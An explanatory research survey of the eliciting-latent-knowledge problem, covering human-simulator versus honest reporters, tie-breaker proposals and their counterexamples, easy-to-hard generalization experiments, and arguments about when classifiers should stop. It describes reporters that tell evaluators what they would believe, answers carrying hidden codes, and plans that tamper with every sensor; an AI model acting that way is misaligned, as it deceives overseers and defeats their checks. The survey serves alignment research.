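The two reporters give the same answer on every plan that people can label correctly. But when a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel a plan, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator because it reproduces the mistake.

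In the doubtful lock example, the classifier received no information that depended on whether the lock worked. In this case, the facts are fixed and the context may contain the answer, so a direct translator would be right whether or not the thief came.

The remaining tie is between two questions, "Is the diamond in the vault?" and "Would a person conclude that the diamond is in the vault?" For a method that receives only labels and internals, these still form a pair of settings, like the two questions about astrology. But the designers know which question they mean, so they can build a preference for the translator into the training procedure, if they can find one that works.

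A recent theorem covers the case where they build in no such preference. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator who rewards a system for answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator earn the same reward throughout training. A training strategy that does not favor one perfect-scoring system over another may therefore produce either a system that tells the truth or one that agrees with the evaluator.

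The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only strategies that judge a system by its behaviour alone, and it shows that they may fail, not that they will. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and the people describe the world with the same variables, which excludes the mismatch of concepts that most worried Christiano and colleagues. Excluding it should make the problem easier, so the assumption does not make the impossibility less serious.

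### Tie-breakers and their counterexamples

A tie-breaker is an extra term in training that is meant to favour the translator when both reporters fit every label. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, offered money for good ones. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes. To win, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples the group had already listed. A counterexample is a coherent description of a predictor and a person for which the proposal would favour a bad reporter. *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

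One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because if the footage is the same whether or not the thief comes, only the translator's answer depends on whether he comes. But a reporter can earn this reward without being a translator, by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would put the chance of a theft at 5%. The reporter takes some digits of the predictor's state that are unrelated to the diamond and answers "stolen" for one in twenty of their possible values. On easy plans the person is certain, so the reporter always gives the person's answer and fits every label. Its answers on hard plans vary with the state but reveal nothing about the diamond.

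A natural fix is to reward answers that are useful, for example to a second AI that has to guess the predictor's internal values. Random answers are hard to use for this. But a reporter can hide information in answers that people cannot check. If asked what is happening on the dark side of the moon, it could choose its answer according to a code that the second AI learns to read, so the answer would be useful even if it were false. The Alignment Research Center considered this a more pessimistic assumption than its earlier counterexamples had needed, and awarded prizes to proposals that only such a code could defeat.

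Another proposal is to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a picture of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, so the tenth takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames of the video. A simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. The translator reports a theft all ten times. The penalty fails if the predictor stores its information as something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes its meaning. The translator's answers then have to jump, and the simulator's may jump less.

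A more gradual approach trains a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and updates the reporter a little each time. For a very simple predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer. Small updates might then preserve the translator, because switching to a simulator would be a larger change. This can fail when a predictor acquires a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a predictor can work cell by cell or follow moving patterns called gliders. Even if the predictor gives the new method very little weight at first, the translator needs a whole new dictionary for it, and adding a simulator for that part may be simpler. The reporter could then translate some of the predictor's calculations and simulate a person for the rest.

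These counterexamples largely depend on the assumption that translation can be much more complex or much slower than simulating a person. Where translation is simpler, a plain preference for simple reporters would favour it. Nobody knows whether this is true of the large models that people would want to question. The counterexamples therefore give good reason to deny that a tie-breaker is guaranteed to work, but rather weak reason to predict that it will fail on a particular model.

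### Research in 2025 and 2026

The search has not produced a tie-breaker with a guarantee. The group's next idea, from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to distinguish cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from those where it forecasts only the appearance of a diamond. One would find out why the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond on ordinary plans, then flag any plan where the same forecast arises for a different reason. This would avoid the need for a full translation. But according to the group's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from 2026, nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the group has mostly put it aside.

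ARC's researchers now work on a more basic problem, estimating how a network behaves by analysing its weights instead of running it on samples. They also want to monitor the network throughout training, because a finished network might be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a predictor's internals were scrambled like this, a complete record of them would still contain the answer, but no feasible method could find it. A record of how training built the network is extra context that might make the answer possible to find. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that the group will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

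*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) returns to the idea of better evaluators. It trains a language model on judgments of varying quality, labels each with its quality, and then asks the model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The prize results had already raised an objection to proposals of this kind. All the training judgments come from evaluators with limits, so asking for an ideal evaluator's answer is itself a hard case. The model might extend the trend in quality all the way to the truth, or it might imitate an evaluator slightly better than the best one in its training data. The method may still be an improvement, because a better evaluator misses fewer thefts.

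Testing such methods is difficult for the same reason. Some researchers train a second model to describe a network's internal values in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some of the usual tests, these descriptions added nothing the second model could not have worked out from the network's input, so a good score on those tests doesn't show that the descriptions draw on the internal values. In experiments on tasks beyond human supervision, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found no technique that did reliably well on all three of its challenges.

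### More sensors and more labels

The owner of the vault could install a sensor that tests the lock on the display case. A working sensor would remove the pair of settings in which the lock may or may not hold, but it would create a new pair, in which the sensor reads "working" either because the lock is sound or because someone has jammed the sensor. A second sensor could monitor the first, and a thief would then have to defeat both. Christiano and colleagues approve of using many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them, because a system that searches through very complicated plans may find a plan that defeats every sensor. In the worst case on their list, tampering completely disconnects the cameras and actuators and replaces them with a convincing simulation. No later test would then reveal the theft, so waiting would not supply the missing label either.

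Better labels have a similar effect. The person who designed a plan can label it, instead of someone who only watches the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The designer exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. The designer's label is correct where the observer's would have been wrong, so it counts against a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter that imitates a person who patiently checks all hundred would still fit every label. It fails only when a plan exploits something that no person understands, such as an obscure fact about how transistors behave. AI assistants could teach people some of these facts, which would enlarge the easy set again and leave fewer plans outside it.

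Each addition to the context removes some pairs of settings that share the same evidence but differ in their correct answers. To remove every such pair, any two admissible settings with the same labels and context must have the same correct answer to every case, which makes the correct answers a function of the evidence. The doubtful lock violates this condition. The predictor's internals may satisfy it, once the designers have said which question they mean. Even then, a classifier has to use the right function, and the human simulator uses a different one.

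In the vault with twenty actuators, if nothing is known about how actuators interact, each of the 1,048,555 hard plans may be safe or unsafe independently of the others. A yes-or-no reading can at best halve the possibilities, so settling every hard plan takes at least as many readings as there are hard plans. A single colour photograph can contain more data than that, but the readings would also have to depend on what would happen under each plan, and a photograph of a closed vault mostly doesn't.

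Knowledge of how the vault works greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose the designers know that a plan is unsafe only if it uses some dangerous pair of actuators, like the two doors. Twenty actuators form 190 pairs, so labels for the 190 plans that use exactly two actuators would settle all the others, including the plan that uses all twenty. People would have to be able to label those 190 plans, but that is far easier than labelling a million. However, if three actuators can be dangerous together when no two of them are, the 190 labels would be the same and some of the answers derived from them would be wrong. To rule that out, people would need either to understand the machinery well enough to see why only pairs matter, or to label the 1,140 plans that use exactly three actuators, which would leave the same doubt about groups of four.

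## What trained models do beyond the cases they were trained on

People who have labelled all 190 two-actuator plans could train a network on them, then label a few hundred three-actuator plans and count the network's mistakes. The count would measure how often a real network learns the intended rule when several rules fit its labels, which the two-settings proof doesn't establish. It would prove nothing about the plans they didn't label. Researchers have run many experiments like this, mostly on language models and with exam questions instead of vault plans.

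### Easy questions in training, hard ones in the test

Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported some of the most encouraging early results in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They used four collections of questions with known answers: science questions for American grades 3 to 8, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and arithmetic word problems. They separated easy from hard mainly by human measures, such as the school grade of a question or the number of steps in its solution. They then gave a language model with 70 billion parameters labelled examples, either eight or ten in its prompt or 160 in a training run, and tested it only on hard questions.

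They compared easy examples with hard ones using a ratio called the *supervision gap recovered*:

$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

Compared with no examples, training on easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement in accuracy on hard questions that training on hard examples gave. Even training on third-grade science questions gave 57% of that improvement on college questions, and training on eighth-grade ones gave 74%. If hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, training on easy questions was usually the better use of the money.

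A model can have a high ratio and still make many mistakes. Suppose it answers 50% of hard questions correctly without examples and 60% with hard examples. If it answers 58% correctly with easy examples, they recover 80% of the gap, but the model still gets 42% of hard questions wrong. The ratio measures the gain from easy examples as a share of the gain from hard ones, so it can be high even when hard examples help little.

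Hase and colleagues think that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has. It had already trained on an enormous amount of text, which surely included college science. The easy examples may only have had to show that correct answers were wanted, with the pretraining text supplying much of the knowledge needed for the hard questions. The experiment couldn't rule out that some of those questions were in the text together with their answers. The result is therefore good evidence about questions whose answers are common knowledge somewhere, but weaker evidence about questions that nobody has answered.

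### Ten levels instead of two

Later studies disagreed about whether easy or hard training examples work better, and Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that the disagreement came partly from relying on human judgments of difficulty. They measured difficulty by which questions language models get wrong. For each of six datasets, they collected the published results of more than 4,000 models and fitted a formula that psychologists use for school tests:

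$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on question } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question is right half the time, and one that is a unit more able is right 73% of the time.

In one study, researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, tested each on the other nine, and compared the results with those of the same model without this extra training. Gains were largest in the bins next to the training bin and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, models trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighbouring bins but got much worse from about the middle of the scale upwards. When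 the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse. Training on hard questions transferred no more reliably to easy ones. On one set of reasoning problems, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on the easy ones.

The two studies mean different things by "hard", so this result does not flatly contradict the earlier one. Kordi and colleagues found that their measure of difficulty has little relation to human measures. The number of steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another. A set of questions that people find hard therefore contains many that are easy for models, and success on those can raise the average for the whole set.

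Human difficulty determines which cases have labels, but whether the classifier is right on an unlabeled case seems to depend more on how hard that case is for the model. If a vault plan confuses people but is simple for the predictor, the 2024 result gives some reason for optimism. If the plan is hard for both, the 2025 result suggests that labels for simple plans may not help and might do harm.

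Some of the weak transfer in the 2025 study may be due to small training sets, since a tenth of its smallest dataset is only about 76 questions. The study also used only one training method, *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and the method appears to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 simple planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the complex problems. The best was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and training favours the better ones.

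The same experiments also tested problems that used the same procedure but a different representation. Training hardly helped on these, and sometimes it hurt. So a case can be very different from the easy training cases without being more complex. A classifier might be more likely to misjudge an easy plan for the vault written in an unfamiliar notation than a complicated plan in the usual one.

Adding hard examples to the training set does not always help, even when their labels are available. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used GRPO to train a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5. A model trained only on the first three levels solved 29.0% of Level 4 problems, so it still failed on about seven in ten. One trained on all five levels, including Level 4, solved 12.5%. Training on the first three levels also worked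 better than training on a random sample of the same size from all five, so the size of the training set does not explain the difference. A small model may solve hard problems too rarely to learn much from attempting them.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied *distillation*, where a student model learns from a teacher model. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on problems rated above 8 on a nine-point scale, learned something useful but generally did worse than students trained on a mixture. This is a problem for anyone who can label only easy cases, because they can't put together such a mixture.

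### Training data that two rules fit equally well

A model may answer a hard exam question wrongly because it learned the wrong rule, or because it learned the right one but lacks the skill to apply it. Some experiments separate these causes by training a model on data that two known rules fit equally well, then testing it on cases where the rules disagree.

The best-known example comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to run and jump through levels, with a reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" both fitted all the rewards. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the right-hand end, and picked up the coin only if it happened to be in the way. It had learned to go right, not to get the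 coin. Going right is probably the simpler rule, so a preference for simple rules made things worse here.

An experiment with language models comes closer to the problem of the honest reporter. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. They then trained a *probe*, a very simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. The model's answers match the truth on prompts with Alice, so a probe trained on those prompts could have learned to track either one. On prompts with Bob, the best probe mostly tracked the truth. It recovered 89% of the drop in a standard ranking score caused by the errors on those prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on.

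Beyond the training cases, the intended rule mostly held inside the language models but not in the game. The language-model result calls for caution because the researchers had added the errors through a short extra training run on models that could already answer correctly. The truth may be much easier to find in such a model than in one whose training never favored representing it separately from what people believe.

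### When another feature is more prominent than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompting methods on data with a feature more salient than truth. Some methods used no labels. An easy-to-hard probe used labels for an extremely simple task, classifying statements that one number is larger than another as true or false.

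In one test, the language model had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The researchers then marked one solution, chosen at random, in one of three ways:

| Feature added to one solution | Fall in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with it | more than 10 percentage points |
| It has extra punctuation | within 5 points |
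| It uses the past or future tense | within 2 points |

None of these features was related to correctness. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on how prominent a feature is in the model's internal values. Agreement with a person is apparently very prominent, unlike grammatical tense.

Results were worse on political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels when prompted for leaning, and nearly all still did when prompted for accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes into a vote. Those methods did not help on a second dataset, of comments from news sites, where most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when prompted for sexual explicitness.

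Correct labels for the easy task did not prevent this, because comparing two numbers never involves politics. A probe that responds to truth in arithmetic and to party in politics fits those labels as well as one that responds to truth everywhere. This resembles the odd question about child-level vocabulary, except that nobody had to invent the unwanted rule. The way the model represents political statements apparently made that rule easier to find than the intended one.

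The probe trained on number comparisons, such as whether 51 is larger than 32, also did surprisingly well at separating malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, although it had never trained on a computer command. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.87 inside a model with 70 billion parameters. The other methods could train on unlabelled commands, but none scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of those commands were safe. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67. Even with a score of 0.87, a probe would rank the malicious sequence as the safer of the two in about one pair in eight.

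These experiments used models from 2024, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and no method retrained the model itself. A newer model that reasons first might do better on the political statements. The results still show that labels for an easy task and a clearly worded question are not always enough to make a classifier follow the intended concept rather than another one.

### Rules trained to disagree

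In all of these experiments, training produces a single rule. Another approach is to search for several rules that fit the labels and then choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method of this kind, called DivDis. The paper illustrates it with labelled pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which can be sorted correctly by either the animal or the background.

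DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called *heads*, each of which is a separate rule $f_i$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i).$$

The first term penalises each head for wrong answers on the labelled pictures. The second uses unlabelled pictures, some showing cows on sand, from the place where people will use the classifier. The *mutual information* $I$ between two heads is zero if one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The optional third term discourages a head from giving all the unlabelled pictures the same answer. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two terms count.

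The second term rules out pairs of heads in which one reverses the other's answer. Such heads always disagree, but they depend on the same feature, and their mutual information is high because either answer reveals the other. A simpler term that rewarded the heads for giving different answers would not rule them out.

To choose a head, DivDis picks the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, though one picture of a cow in the desert might be enough, and DivDis keeps the head that does best.

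Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. The labelled pictures showed only waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a classifier could get every label right from the background alone. On the group of pictures where each method did worst, two independently trained networks had an accuracy of 34.8%, and DivDis had 82.4%. Training several networks is therefore not enough by itself, because they tend to learn the same convenient rule.

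In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, and the task was to identify the vehicle. In the labelled pictures, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Ordinary methods did no better than guessing on new combinations, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. On tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled ones, 90.4% of DivDis's answers about tumours were right, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative. It did less well on photographs of faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, while a rival method reached 81.1% when it could use extra annotations for tuning.

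DivDis normally used 16 new labels but sometimes needed only one to find the better head. People could easily supply these labels, as they could for the American tank in sunshine, but not for a sufficiently clever theft.

Designers can choose between the heads without new labels. Lee and colleagues used a technique that highlights the part of a picture each head depends on. One head depended on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knows that the labels are about vehicles can pick the second. This is promising because it uses something the designers know and the labels don't contain. However, the heads must depend on features that people can recognise, and a few thousand numbers from inside a predictor are harder to interpret than a highlighted patch on a photograph.

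### What the unlabelled cases have to contain

DivDis depends on the unlabelled pictures. If they too show only cows on grass and camels on sand, a head that goes by the animal and a head that goes by the background will never disagree on them, so the second term does not push training to separate the two.

*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) had already found this problem in a related method, *self-training*, where a model labels the unlabelled pictures and then trains on its own labels. The models had to tell men from women in photographs, and in the labelled photographs every woman was blond and no man was. When the unlabelled photographs had the same pattern, models that relied on hair colour labelled them almost perfectly. Nothing in those photographs could correct the models, and self-training barely changed their accuracy.

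*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that trains its rules one after another. It varied the proportion of unlabelled examples in which the two features occurred together. Neither method was best in every scenario, and the performance of both depended heavily on that proportion. For the vault, people would need a collection of plans in which real thefts and misleading footage occur separately often enough. They couldn't identify those plans, so they couldn't check the proportion or tell which of the two methods to use.

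Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, has worked on the same problem under the name *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where features that used to appear together no longer do. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he imagines an AI that is rewarded for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. Once the AI can change the text, it can produce unsmiling faces marked "happy". It should then notice that the smile and the word no longer always appear together, and come up with several possible explanations of what the reward was for.

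Many features can fit the same labels. In Armstrong's example, each image shows one digit above another, and two zeros have one label while two ones have the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit also fits the labels, so the images have hundreds of usable features. According to Armstrong, the unlabelled data determine which features are worth separating. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one make the upper and lower digits the natural candidates, whereas images that join the left half of one digit to the right half of another would suggest a different pair.

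Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later returned to the coin game and reported, in *CoinRun*, that their agent learned to get the coin without any new information about rewards. The agent explored levels with the coin in different places, and Fortune (2023) reported that it needed 50 such examples.

This result does not contradict the two-settings proof. If the designers had wanted the agent to go right, they would have supplied the same rewards and levels, so the agent's preference for the coin must have come from its design. That design suited this game, but the experiment does not show how well it would suit a concept less conspicuous than a coin.

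Armstrong argues that a designer might get an AI to learn roughly the right goal by ruling out the one that best fits the training data. An AI trained on videos of happy people, for example, might conclude that its goal is to produce such videos. He expects actual human happiness to be among the next candidates, far ahead of stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. In AXRP, he calls this a strong belief but says he hasn't proved it. DivDis offers a little support, since two heads were enough to find the intended feature in pictures of birds and vehicles. But the researchers had built the data around two features, so they knew in advance that a short list would be enough.

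### Right on average and right every time

Nearly all of these scores are averages, and a model can have a high average but still be unreliable on particular questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their exam has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question several times.

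On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right on every try at every variant in a family, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. On average, then, a model made at least one mistake in about one family in seven. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

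Repeating a question and taking the most common answer would remove some of these errors, but not those a model makes on every try of a particular variant. Extra reasoning was of limited help because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where it helped much less than on text.

The researchers used an original question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. The drop still matters for guarantees, because people can label every question in the exam, the concepts are familiar, and the variants differ only slightly. If an average of 97% can fall to 86% under those conditions, a high average on hard cases is weak evidence that a classifier is right on each of them. The evidence is weaker still for the SmartVault, where the search for plans tends to find the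 classifier's mistakes.

### Hard cases without an answer key

The researchers in these experiments could score the models on hard questions because they already had the answers, which they kept out of training. Hase and colleagues tested their model on college questions, which were harder than the ones it was trained on but which a professor could have labelled. They acknowledge that their results may not hold for questions where almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label, such as open scientific problems.

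Let $L$ be all the cases that somebody could label, given enough time, money and expertise. It contains the easy set and every case in every test. Suppose two settings have the same correct labels throughout $L$ but different ones for some case $x$ outside it. The training labels and test answers are the same in both settings, so a classifier trained on those labels gives the same answer for $x$ in both and is wrong in at least one, even if its test score is perfect. Better tests can rule out settings that differ inside $L$, which may be most of the ones worth worrying about, but they can't rule out settings that differ only outside it.

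Accuracy can fall steadily as the gap in difficulty grows and still drop suddenly just outside $L$, so extending the trend may not give a good estimate of accuracy on cases beyond the reach of any expert. When experts supply the labels, a reporter that simulates an expert gets a perfect score, as does one that translates honestly. The two first give different answers outside $L$, where experts can no longer label the cases.

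Researchers can partly get around this by using labels from people or models with limited knowledge, then grading the results against more accurate labels. In the experiment on political statements, researchers similarly withheld the true ratings from the methods and used them only for grading. Such experiments are most informative when a method fails. If a method meant to detect accuracy detects political leaning instead, researchers can see the mistake and have little reason to trust the method on cases they can't check. Success is weaker evidence, because the limits of a labeller in an experiment may not resemble the real limits of human experts.

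Some test scores also overstate performance in ways that are easy to miss. A probe trained without labels sorts statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is the true one. Canavan and colleagues picked whichever option scored better, which requires the answer key. They also used labelled mathematics problems to choose which layer of the network to examine. For a real hard case, both choices would be guesses. Kordi and colleagues note that some test questions may also have been in their models' training text. A remembered answer can look the same as one the model worked out, but the training text can't contain the answer to a question that nobody has solved.

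In mathematics, people can sometimes score a case that none of them could have answered. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check such a proof line by line even if no person could have found it, so $L$ reaches well beyond what people can solve unaided. Most questions about the physical world have no equivalent of a proof checker. Canavan and colleagues envision using these methods, for example, to detect AI systems that break the law in ways no human would notice. If a method missed such cases, people would see no errors, and they might not learn that it had failed until a catastrophe.

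## Whether a system can tell where to stop

When nobody can check a classifier's answers to hard cases, the classifier has to recognise which cases to leave unanswered. It can do this by abstaining wherever the remaining rules disagree, but only if the true rule is among them. Flint and colleagues doubted that an automatic method could find the right place to stop. They reasoned that if a method can safely take one step beyond the easy set, it can take another from there, and nothing in the labels marks any step as the last.

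### One safe step after another

Flint and colleagues' argument relies on predictors that do *useful computation* for a question, meaning that some simple function of the predictor's internal values gives a classifier that is both conservative and helpful. In the SmartVault, for instance, the average activity of two neurons might be enough to approve one safe plan that uses two actuators, without ever approving a plan that loses the diamond. They imagine a method that finds such a function whenever the predictor has one. In each round, people would train a predictor that does useful computation relative to the current easy set $E$, use the method to get a classifier from it, and add the newly approved plans to $E$.

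Each round may need a different predictor. One could predict later video frames from earlier ones, another the bottom half of each frame from the top half, and another the plan from the footage. Flint and colleagues expect predictors trained on such different tasks to learn different facts about the vault.

The process stops only when no available predictor does useful computation relative to $E$. Flint and colleagues assume that this never happens while any case is still outside $E$, so the process can't stop until it has covered every case. (The assumption fails if the true answer to every remaining case is NO, because a conservative classifier can't approve any of them. Its answers are still correct, though, because it answers NO to them all.) Labels for plans with a single actuator would therefore lead to correct answers for every plan, however complicated.

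Flint and colleagues suspect that a method with a safety guarantee must generalise either not at all or very far. A method that never stops has to apply people's concepts to situations nobody has considered. To stop in time, a method has to recognise situations that would make people change their concepts if they understood what was happening. Flint and colleagues argue that both abilities require an understanding of human values, because people change their concepts to suit their goals. The labels can't have supplied this understanding, since they only record answers to factual questions such as whether the diamond is in the vault.

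### How far the repetition gets

The classifier that learns to ignore one more blank space in each round can make safe progress forever without improving much. Even after infinitely many rounds, plenty is left to improve, so the process never stops in the sense that the argument requires. One of the post's authors accepted this and suggested a stronger guarantee, that each round solves a fixed share of the remaining cases. If that share were 10%, fewer than 1% would be left after 44 rounds. But the argument was interesting because it seemed to need only one new case per round. It is much harder to believe that a method could solve a tenth of all remaining cases every time, so showing that such a method leads to something incredible is less of an achievement.

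Repetition also adds no information. Suppose one round produces a YES with 99% confidence. If people record it as "99% sure", they add nothing they couldn't have calculated from the original labels. If they record it as certain, later rounds build on a label that may be wrong. The rounds might still be a slow way of extracting what the original labels contain, as the authors replied. In the vault where only pairs of actuators can be dangerous, 190 labels settle more than a million plans. This is believable because most of the information comes from the designers' knowledge about pairs. So whether a few labels can plausibly settle every case depends on what else people know, and Flint and colleagues' general disbelief is a weak argument.

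One commenter traced the surprising conclusion to the assumption that useful computation never runs out, and considered the assumption too strong. Flint and colleagues had written that it would be rather surprising to reach a point where unanswered cases remain but no prediction task helps with any of them. The vault with two doors shows how much they are assuming. If the lock on the display case works, "approve every plan" is a very simple function that is both conservative and helpful, so any predictor formally does useful computation. If the lock is broken, no predictor does, because no conservative classifier can approve the plan with both doors open. Because the method assumes useful computation, somebody has to know whether the lock works before starting another round. Anyone who could recognise predictors that do useful computation would already know where to stop, but Flint and colleagues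 leave open whether people can recognise them.

Another commenter noticed that the set of cases seems to grow during the argument. At first it contains only cases with a definite answer, and the designers may leave out a plan that grinds the diamond to dust. By the end, the imagined classifier is applying the concept of a diamond to situations where people would have to revise it. But the assumption about useful computation must then hold for the larger set too. People who can't believe that a classifier would be right about such strange situations have no reason to believe that useful computation would be available in those situations either.

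Errors are a problem even for a very good method. Suppose that half of the 1,048,576 plans for twenty actuators are safe, and that a method adds one plan per round and is wrong once in every 1,024 rounds on average. Finding all the safe plans takes about 524,000 rounds. If the errors are independent, the chance of making none is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{524{,}000} \approx 10^{-222}.$$

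The expected number of errors is about 512, even if wrong labels from early rounds cause no errors later. For a 99% chance of an error-free run, the method could be wrong only about once in 52 million rounds.

The commenter who made this calculation also pointed out that, with 500 actuators, the process could take $2^{499}$ rounds, while the universe has had time for only about $2^{399}$ operations. One of the authors replied that the process only has to be possible in principle, which is a fair answer to the point about time but doesn't address errors. The authors agreed that no real method would be absolutely accurate, and they suspected that their argument would also work for much weaker safety guarantees. The calculation suggests that it doesn't. With even a small error rate per round, the repetition no longer produces a classifier that is right about everything, so the method can't be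 rejected for leading to that incredible result.

### The pilot, the dog and the diamond

The claim about values doesn't depend on the repetition. Flint and colleagues support it with the example of a paragliding event whose organisers needed to know which pilots had a licence. The question had a definite answer for every pilot. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country, without a local licence. The organisers fitted this pilot in without much difficulty, but they could have done so in several reasonable ways, and they chose one based on their goals.

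Goals can affect how people extend a concept, but a classifier may not need to know those goals in order to stop. A commenter pointed out that every known pilot was either both licensed and experienced or neither, so a learner could notice this and decline to judge a pilot who was only one of the two. The organisers could then decide.

One author answered with a harder example. A robotic surgeon considers a plan that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, with left and right exchanged down to the last molecule. Every organ would work perfectly. But many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, so the mirrored dog could not live on any food on Earth and would starve within days. An owner who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would find nothing wrong, even after examining the dead dog. Nobody would mind if a plan mirrored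 the diamond in the vault, though. The author concluded that a classifier needs information about what people value in dogs and diamonds to detect that mirroring goes too far with the dog but not with the diamond.

The learner can treat the mirrored dog and the mirrored diamond differently because of facts about food and crystals, without knowing what anybody cares about. "All the organs work" and "the animal can live on ordinary food" are two natural rules for "healthy". They give the same answer for every labelled dog but different answers for the mirrored one, so a learner that has kept both rules will abstain. Mirroring doesn't move the diamond out of the vault, and a perfect diamond crystal is its own mirror image, so natural rules for "the diamond is in the vault" all give the same answer.

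The example is a problem for any method that relies on asking people. The owner would see that the mirrored dog was lively and breathing normally, and would confidently call it healthy. A person who doesn't know which facts matter may not feel unsure, so the learner has to find the relevant rule elsewhere, perhaps in a predictor that has learned enough biochemistry to forecast that the dog will die.

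### Cases that nobody has decided

Another commenter questioned whether every case needs a true answer. If a plan takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, whether it is still the same diamond can stay an open question. The classifier only has to recognise the easy cases, answer some hard ones that are clear, and call the rest ambiguous. A search for plans can still succeed by looking for one that leaves the diamond clearly safe. Similarly, people can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding, for every possible arrangement of molecules, whether it counts as a person.

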